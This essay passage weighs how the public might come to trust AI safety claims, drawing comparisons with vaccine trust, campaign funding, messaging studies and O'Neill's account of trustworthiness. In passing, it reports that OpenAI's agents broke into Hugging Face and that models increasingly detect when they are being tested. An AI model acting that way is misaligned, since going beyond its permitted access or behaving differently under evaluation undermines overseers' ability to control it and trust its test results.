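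Some critics would reject any such contract. *An Uncomfortable Union*, a blog post, quotes Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, who argue that there is no ethical way to use AI because companies built the models on plagiarised work and the benefits go to a few powerful firms. Their moral position is coherent, but no evidence about a safeguard could change it, so their opposition doesn't help parents tell a good safeguard from a bad one.

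### Campaign money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors funded groups on both sides of the argument over regulation in the November 2026 elections. One of the best known, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single set of national rules and argues that differing state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Anthropic argued that companies building AI are responsible for making sure it serves the public.

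Voters could not tell these groups apart by whether an AI company had funded them, because AI companies had funded both. The groups' names don't help either. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most American voters do not trust AI company leaders to decide in society's interest. Voters can apply that distrust to an advertisement only if they know who funded it. American law requires such groups to disclose many of their donors, but in filings that journalists read and most voters do not.

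Some of the advertising hardly mentioned AI. Allies of Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, over his former employer's work for immigration enforcement. Such ads may help defeat a candidate, but voters learned nothing from them about whether the law was good. Election results are also poor evidence of how campaign groups affected public beliefs about AI, since voters were weighing many other issues.

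### Choosing the message that works

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners who worry about AI catastrophe should mostly avoid talking about it. They say warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected with their own lives. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and the paper openly aims to mobilise people.

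On 20 and 21 October 2025 the team surveyed 1,063 Americans to test 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared on average about three times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in all. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

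The method ranks messages well because people have to choose between them and cannot call everything important. But the scores are relative. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been powerful, so the test does not show that warnings of extinction are ineffective. Each theme's score also depends on only three messages. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health.

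Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but their respondents chose the most compelling message, which may not be the one that would get them to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the winning theme may not mobilise anyone. The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By September 2026 most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned about human survival, and the subject may no longer seem so remote.

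The test did not cover accuracy, and the paper's advice on this point is uncomfortable. It explains that vivid cases, such as the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. It then recommends using such stories to make AI a more important political issue, "regardless of how common they may be". The defence is that the harms are real and that rules won on behalf of children might also reduce larger risks. But a campaign that works by making a rare event seem common has the same effect as adding up the deaths reported in VAERS. It could also backfire if parents who joined a campaign about chatbots later found that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction and had focused on children because that message tested well.

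### An evening at Harvard

A direct argument about extinction can still change minds, at least among people who have come to hear one. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's beliefs before and after the event.

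About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median can only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times.

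| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, which could be because they had the most to learn or because they were the easiest to persuade. Only two of the ten experts changed theirs, too few to show which explanation is right. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. Some of that may be justified, but about an hour with one advocate and a well-prepared sceptic is little basis for confidence.

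It is impossible to say whether the talk made the audience more accurate. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development and AI has advanced a great deal since. The talk moved newcomers away from the researchers' estimates and towards Soares's, which made them more accurate only if he was nearer the truth. The study had no comparison group, some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and Soares helped to write the paper. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, whereas most people at a parish or union branch meeting would have come for some other reason.

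### Experiments on messengers in China

*Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in China, the closest one to the vaccine messenger trials. In it, 635 adults saw a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, for 40 seconds. The post described a visible or an invisible AI risk and came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Participants rated how credible the information was, how much they feared AI, and how much they trusted AI and science before and after reading.

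Zhang has published the data but apparently not the results. About 106 people saw each source, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between two sources only if it was at least roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and it could miss a modest one. It measured trust, fear and credibility, but not whether participants understood the risk any better. The six sources do not include a religious leader, a union or a neighbour, and people in a country with a different press and government may rank these sources differently from Americans.

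In an earlier Chinese experiment, run in May 2024 and reported in *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 university students fictional posts criticising AI, from accounts that varied in how expert they looked. Strangely, students rated AI as more useful and easier to use when the critic looked more expert, and also when the criticism was more emotional. One possible reason is that the expert accounts were modelled on real ones, including those of AI company executives and people who regularly recommend AI products, so the profiles may have promoted AI while the posts criticised it. The scales, adapted from a questionnaire about internet banking, measured what students thought of AI as a tool, so a student could rate AI as more useful while also coming to see it as more dangerous.

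People often trust AI while being aware of its risks. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, found that those who trust AI need not be less aware of its risks, which it calls "vigilant trust". The survey cannot show what causes what, but it is a reason not to read a rise in trust as a fall in caution. An intermediary could make people both more willing to use a chatbot and more careful with it.

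None of these experiments used a pastor, a union representative or a parents' group, and none measured how accurate people's beliefs were. No trial appears to have shown that a community intermediary makes people's beliefs about AI more accurate. The vaccine trials are a poor substitute because most counted whether people took a vaccine, and someone who has just heard that an AI company's monitoring has gaps has no equivalent action to take.

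Such a trial would not be hard to design. A union could brief members in randomly chosen branches on a few facts, such as how many runs went wrong in the UK institute's test or what its agreement with Microsoft covers, and some months later compare their answers with those of members in other branches. Nobody knows the correct probability of extinction, but researchers' opinions about it can be surveyed, as the Czech team surveyed doctors, and the briefed members could at least be asked how the experts are divided.

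## Where the comparison with vaccination holds and where it fails

Until someone runs a trial of community intermediaries on AI, most of the evidence about them will come from vaccination. How useful that evidence is for AI depends on how similar the two subjects are. In a July 2026 essay for Project Syndicate, reprinted by The Manila Times, Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at the University of Oxford, argued that they are very similar.

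### Woods's argument

Woods assumes that most people cannot evaluate a vaccine trial or a safety claim about machine learning. Their trust in a technology therefore depends on whether they think it is safe, good for society and in responsible hands, and on their confidence in the institutions that develop, sell and regulate it, so anyone who weakens those institutions also weakens belief in their safety claims. Woods concludes that AI companies, which need customers and permits for data centres, should help governments regulate well. She thinks Elon Musk and others who attacked the federal government have made Americans more resistant to the AI they are now selling.

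Lay people mostly cannot check the evidence, but sometimes they know more than the experts. *In Communities We Trust* (Wang, Rodriguez Morales and colleagues, 2021), a University of Michigan report on the causes of vaccine hesitancy, describes the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Scientists first called the fallout there negligible. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, saying the ban would last three weeks, and then extended it indefinitely. The farmers suspected the sheep were taking in radioactivity from the grass, but the scientists kept insisting that levels would soon fall. In Flint, Michigan, residents complained for months about their water before specialists confirmed that they were right.

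Users can have this kind of knowledge about a chatbot's mistakes, but not about safeguards against catastrophe. Woods's premise is probably truer of those safeguards than of vaccines.

Her evidence that trust follows institutions is weaker. The share of Americans who called vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 40 percent in 2024, a drop Woods attributes mainly to declining trust in institutions. But respondents were rating importance, and a parent who has never seen measles may think the vaccine matters less while believing everything the authorities say about its safety. In Public Seminar (2020), the philosophy student Tarun Jose Kattumana describes a model by two American vaccine specialists in which this complacency sets off a cycle like the one with smallpox in the nineteenth century. Kattumana objects that the model cannot explain why the COVID-19 pandemic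 hardened some people's opposition to vaccines, so complacency is not a full explanation either.

Genetically modified food is a better example for Woods, because doubts about it can't come from forgetting a disease. Only 27 percent of Americans thought such food was safe in 2020, although about 88 percent of surveyed scientists did. Woods also points out that people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are more excited about AI than Americans are, and that at least half of them trust their government to do what is right, compared with 39 percent of Americans. These four countries fit the argument but cannot establish it, since just as many might not fit it. The release of ChatGPT is also a simpler explanation for some of the worry about AI. It came out between 2021 and 2023, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent to 52 percent.

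The inference from weaker institutions to weaker belief needs two changes. First, belief depends on whom people turn to next. Kattumana notes that people who stop trusting medical experts usually start trusting somebody else, such as practitioners of alternative medicine, and Woods herself says that people who lose faith in government turn to the groups they identify with. Second, claims about danger need to be separated from claims about safeguards. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and most also fear that AI could threaten human survival, so low trust in the industry has undermined its claims about safeguards without stopping people from believing in the danger. To undermine both kinds of claim, someone would have to discredit the evaluators and government laboratories that people could otherwise turn to. In the United States, trust in government is already low. Gordon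 (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, cites a poll in which 27 percent of Americans trusted the federal government.

### Lost trust or lack of knowledge

*Vaccine Hesitancy in the Industrialized North* defends more fully Woods's view that knowledge is not the main problem. Goldenberg argues there that most hesitant parents want the best for their children but have little trust in the experts who are supposed to guide them, and many say their doctors silenced them when they raised concerns. She rejects the popular idea of a "war on science", in which people doubt vaccines because they are scientifically illiterate, prone to mental errors or hostile to expertise. Treating hesitant parents as an enemy makes compulsion seem the only policy left and lets the experts avoid asking what they did to lose people's trust.

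Much of the evidence that vaccine hesitancy comes from distrust rather than ignorance is parents' own accounts, and few people would describe themselves as ignorant. The Czech charts of doctors' views raised vaccination by correcting a mistaken belief, without repairing anyone's relationship with a doctor. But people presumably trusted doctors already, and the same information from a distrusted source might have achieved nothing. Kattumana seems about right that hesitancy involves both ignorance and a warranted fear that people in power do not care about everyone equally.

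Wang and colleagues, who cite Goldenberg, blame institutions more firmly. They name two main causes of mistrust, the failures of scientific and regulatory bodies and the mistreatment of marginalised groups, and argue that false information spreads because of them. Some of the mistreatment is current. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native women are two to three times as likely as white women to die from causes related to pregnancy, so a Black mother may have present-day reasons to doubt her hospital.

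Goldenberg thinks arguments over vaccine science often stand in for arguments over values, such as how far the state may intrude on the family. Woods lists worries about AI that are also about values, including lost jobs, government surveillance and the concentration of benefits among the powerful. If Goldenberg is right and the same holds for AI, companies will gain little from explaining their technology better to people whose complaint is about something else. A worker who expects a model to take her job would still have reason to dislike it even if an evaluator showed beyond doubt that its safeguard works, though her reason would not be evidence that the safeguard is broken.

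### Vaccines last decades and models last months

Doctors have given some childhood vaccines for more than half a century, and their knowledge of these vaccines comes largely from monitoring many millions of children. A trial would need about 30,000 vaccinated babies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, as RotaShield's did. Monitoring after approval can find such harms because the vaccine stays the same while more children receive it.

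An AI model builds up a record of use much faster than a vaccine does, since it may have millions of conversations in a day. But its developer replaces it within months, and the old model's record is an uncertain guide to the new one. Outside reviews can take a large part of that time, as METR's first review of Anthropic's August report did. Safeguards against misuse also face opponents who study them. A filter that blocked every dangerous request for a year may fail the day after somebody publishes a way around it, whereas parents who refuse the measles vaccine do not make it less effective in the children who receive it.

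The best reply is that people also take new vaccines. Wang and colleagues report that 263 COVID-19 vaccines were in development by March 2021. Two of the vaccines already in use relied on a technology that no regulator had previously approved for people. Kattumana thought it reasonable to worry that speed might compromise safety. Manufacturers change the flu vaccine in most years to match the strains in circulation, so its users rely more on the method of making and testing it than on the record of any one version. In *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020), the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposes something similar for software. His four-part evaluation is based on drug development, in which small safety tests lead to larger trials and then to surveillance after approval.

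A sound evaluation procedure is weaker evidence about the next AI model than about the next flu vaccine. This year's flu vaccine differs from last year's in a small and known way, while a new AI model can have abilities that its developer did not plan, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The evaluator's own record therefore matters more for AI, because the same evaluator may still be working after ten models have been replaced.

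### Most people never decide about AI

Parents accept or refuse a vaccine, and the health service records their decisions. But few people decide whether a company runs thousands of AI agents on its own computers, and there is no equivalent of vaccine uptake to measure belief in a safety claim. A campaign that misled people about AI could therefore go on for years without anyone noticing.

The lack of a decision also changes people's incentives. A parent who is wrong about a vaccine may end up with a sick child, so they have good reason to ask the doctor a few questions. A citizen who is wrong about an AI company's monitoring suffers no more than everyone else, and being right would have changed almost nothing. Most people in that position will sensibly spend their time on other things and adopt the view of someone they trust. Lupia and McCubbins were writing about voters, who are in the same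 position, so their model may fit AI safety claims better than it fits vaccines.

Goldenberg gives part of a reply by describing vaccination as a civic act as well as a personal decision. Each vaccinated child helps to protect others, and governments fund and sometimes require the doses. The public can also block a technology collectively. Woods notes that opposition after the 2011 Fukushima accident led Germany to close all its nuclear power plants. *America Hates AI and Politicians Are Lining Up to Exploit That* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative American site PJ Media, cites figures from the data service Heatmap Pro showing that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance.

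People can say no to AI, but a cancelled data centre is weak evidence of what they believe about it. Residents may object to the noise, the electricity bill or the loss of farmland, even if the company has a flawless safety record. Consultation might draw out their actual views. Gordon, who has helped local governments run public meetings for nearly two decades, says that officials reliably collect people's opinions but seldom act on them. A town that asked its residents about AI and ignored the answers would probably lose some of their trust.

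### When doubt is the right response

Vaccination campaigns can measure success by uptake because approved vaccines are nearly always worth taking. Doing the same with AI safeguards would be dangerous because a larger share of the claims about them may be false. Suppose a listener can either believe every claim or follow an independent intermediary like the one in the earlier example, which endorsed 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. The table shows how many mistakes she would make in 1,000 claims, counting both the false claims she believes and the true claims she rejects.

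| Share of claims that are true | Mistakes if she believes every claim | Mistakes if she follows the intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 50 | 105 |
| 60 percent | 400 | 140 |

Telling people to believe every claim works better than having them follow an intermediary this fallible when 95 percent of claims are true, but much worse when only 60 percent are. The two policies do equally well at about 89 percent. These figures treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If believing in a broken safeguard is worse than doubting a sound one, as it is for someone who relies on the safeguard, following the intermediary remains the better policy up to a higher share of true claims.

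Nobody knows what share of AI safety claims are true, and the 60 percent is only an illustration. But if the share is anywhere near that, the habit of encouraging belief has to end. The measure of success would then be how much more people believed the well-supported claims than the badly supported ones. A church that raised its members' belief in both by the same amount would not have helped them tell the two apart.

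This difference can be overstated, because doubt has been necessary in vaccination too. Doctors were right to stop using RotaShield, and Filipino parents would have been right to ask more about Dengvaxia. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on computer science and law, argues more generally that distrust, and the vigilance that comes with it, may protect people from exploitation.

Organised doubt is harder to handle in vaccination, though, because so many people are ready to misread it. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the American government has a new initiative to expand research into possible vaccine injuries, and that some medical organisations question how people will perceive it. Such research is normally good, but their concern makes sense with Kennedy in charge of the health department. AI evaluators do not have this problem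 yet. Looking for failures is their ordinary job, and a report that one spent three weeks trying to break a safeguard doesn't by itself alarm anyone.

### Companies that vouch for their own models

The CDC recommends vaccines that other organisations make and sell, whereas AI developers mostly vouch for their own models. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, listeners have less reason to think that a developer shares their interests, so the paid intermediary's row in the earlier table is the better guide to how much a developer's claims should change their minds.

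Medical regulators are less independent than they look. Wang and colleagues describe the American regulator's approval of the painkiller Vioxx, which turned out to raise the risk of serious heart disease. Four of the six members of the approval committee had financial ties to the drug's manufacturer, Merck, and served under waivers. When one of the regulator's own scientists confirmed the danger, his supervisors pressed him to change his conclusions. Governments may also have a stake in a product without selling it. The United States put more than $10 billion into developing and buying COVID-19 vaccines, which gave it a reason to want them to succeed.

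The difference is one of degree, but it is large. The medicines regulator can refuse to license a poor product, while no American agency has had that power over an AI model. Aviation, which the Michigan report also discusses, is a closer comparison. From 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration let manufacturers certify much of their own work, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying 96 percent of its own. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia and then in Ethiopia. Even after the second crash the agency said it saw no systemic problem, though investigators later traced the fault to sensors in the flight control system. A Boeing engineer had warned supervisors about the sensor, but the company did not have to tell the regulator.

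Self-certification does not always end this way. Boeing's engineers had certified a great deal of sound work since 2005, but the regulator could not reliably notice when the company was wrong. Embedded evaluators at AI companies are an attempt to catch such errors, but *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* warns that external review does not build trust when people also distrust the reviewers, and that disclosure to a distrustful public can feed misunderstanding. A regulator with the power to refuse approval would resolve concerns about the developers' conflict of interest only among people who trusted the regulator.

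### O'Neill on trustworthiness

Much of the advice drawn from vaccination for AI is about how to raise trust, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks is the wrong goal. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament in London, she calls having more trust a "stupid aim". The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. Trustworthiness depends on competence, honesty and reliability in a particular matter. For example, she would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

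O'Neill argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* that reports of other people's general attitudes, such as polls, are useful to advertisers and campaigners who want to influence those people, but of little or no help to someone deciding whom to trust.

In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use. Many systems do only one of these. For example, hospitals get patients to sign consent forms they cannot understand, which protects the hospital but doesn't inform the patients. Anthropic's risk report is more useful than these forms because specialists can use it, but a parent or a parish priest cannot.

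Onora O'Neill prefers evidence like the returns policy of the shop where she buys her socks. The shop takes them back without asking questions, so it loses money if the socks are bad, and accepting that risk gives her a reason to believe it. The Monrovia canvasser made himself vulnerable in a similar way when he wrote his phone number on the walls. An AI developer could do so by giving up its right to cut an evaluator's report, or by accepting liability for a safeguard that fails.

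One of O'Neill's arguments is weaker. In the 2009 lecture she says that trust fell during decades when governments increased accountability, and concludes that something must be wrong with the remedy. But in the parliamentary talk she says that polls over time contain little evidence that trust fell. If she is right in the talk, the lecture's paradox mostly disappears, although consent forms are still useless to the patients who sign them.

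In *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, Alfano and Huijts draw on the philosopher Karen Jones to argue that trustworthiness does little good if nobody can detect it. People who would gain from a trustworthy institution have to guess whether to rely on it, and the institution misses out on the resources and respect it has earned. So institutions have to signal their trustworthiness as well as be trustworthy. Alfano and Huijts suggest that an institution can signal it by being open about how it reasons, including which considerations it finds compelling, and by asking people whom the public already trusts to vouch for it.

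O'Neill can accept most of this, because she too asks institutions to provide simple evidence that they are trustworthy, but she disagrees about risk. She points out that untrustworthy people have to disguise themselves, so they will use any signal that is easy to send. For example, a developer can hire a popular spokesman whether or not its safeguards work.

Alfano and Huijts also limit vouching to a single field. They argue that if you trust someone in a field, and that person trusts someone else in it, you have a reason to trust the third person, since people who are competent in a field are usually good at spotting competence in it. Trust in the Pope's moral judgement therefore does not carry over to what he says about a company's monitoring, unless he is also good at judging whom to believe about it.

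Another objection is that trust can be worth giving before it is earned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trusting an untrustworthy person is sometimes justified, often because something valuable will come of it. Liberia's health ministry could not wait until it had improved to ask people to bury Ebola victims safely. But its canvassers succeeded by offering evidence about themselves, which is O'Neill's recommendation on a smaller scale. The case for trusting in advance is weaker still for AI companies. A neighbour may live up to the trust people place in him, but it is hard to see why strangers' trust would lead a company to fix its monitoring.

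O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness also helps counter a trick that the public-policy scholar Don Moynihan, in *The Trust Trap* (2026), sums up as "People don't trust this institution, so we need to take charge." His examples include Jeff Bezos, who cited polls on distrust of the media to justify cancelling a *Washington Post* endorsement before the 2024 election, and Kennedy at the health department. If low trust were itself the problem, anyone who promised to raise it would have a claim to power. If the problem is trustworthiness, the newcomers have to show what the institution did wrong and why they would do better. Spiegelhalter applied the same lesson to software in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), a talk at a conference of AI researchers. In his slides, he cites O'Neill and says that organisations should not aim to increase trust.

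### The trouble with famous cases

Woods's examples are vaccines, modified food, Fukushima and the banks after 2008, all of which lost public trust. A fair test would also include technologies that kept public trust, and places where trust in the same technology survived a shock. After Fukushima, Germany closed its nuclear plants while neighbouring France kept running its own, so the accident is only part of the explanation for the German closures.

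Wang and colleagues explain how they chose their 24 cases of failure, which include Flint, Vioxx and the space shuttle *Challenger*. They read about past epidemics and vaccination campaigns, saw coercion and mistreatment, and then looked for similar failures. This method is good for finding ways institutions lose trust, but it cannot show how often they fail and keep it, because the researchers were not looking for such cases. American parents went back to the polio vaccine within months of the Cutter disaster, so a list of failures that led to mistrust would leave that case out. Japan's HPV scare would also fit the list poorly, since trust collapsed there without any proven harm from the vaccine.

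O'Neill says in her lecture on audit that untrustworthy behaviour gets attention while trustworthy behaviour seems too ordinary to record, so a few scandals cannot show whether a whole profession is dishonest or getting worse. The vaccination cases have the same bias. Only five of Nigeria's 36 states joined the polio boycott, yet it is far better known than the Kenyan bishops' failed attempt. Someone who knew only about Kano would think that religious leaders can stop a vaccination campaign at will.

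Selected cases can refute a general rule, as Cutter refutes the idea that a harmful product always destroys trust. They can also show how something happens in enough detail for people to watch for it elsewhere, such as critics deciding in advance to reject a check's result. But they cannot establish how likely something is. Nobody can work out from Wakefield, Abbottabad and the CDC's committee how likely a trusted body is to be captured in a given year, and a reader who has just gone through all three will probably guess too high.

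The record of AI incidents is also biased because much of what the public knows depends on disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute supply most of the detailed cases, partly because they published accounts of their own failures. A developer that kept a worse failure quiet would not appear in the record, and ranking organisations by known incidents would make some of the most open ones look worst.
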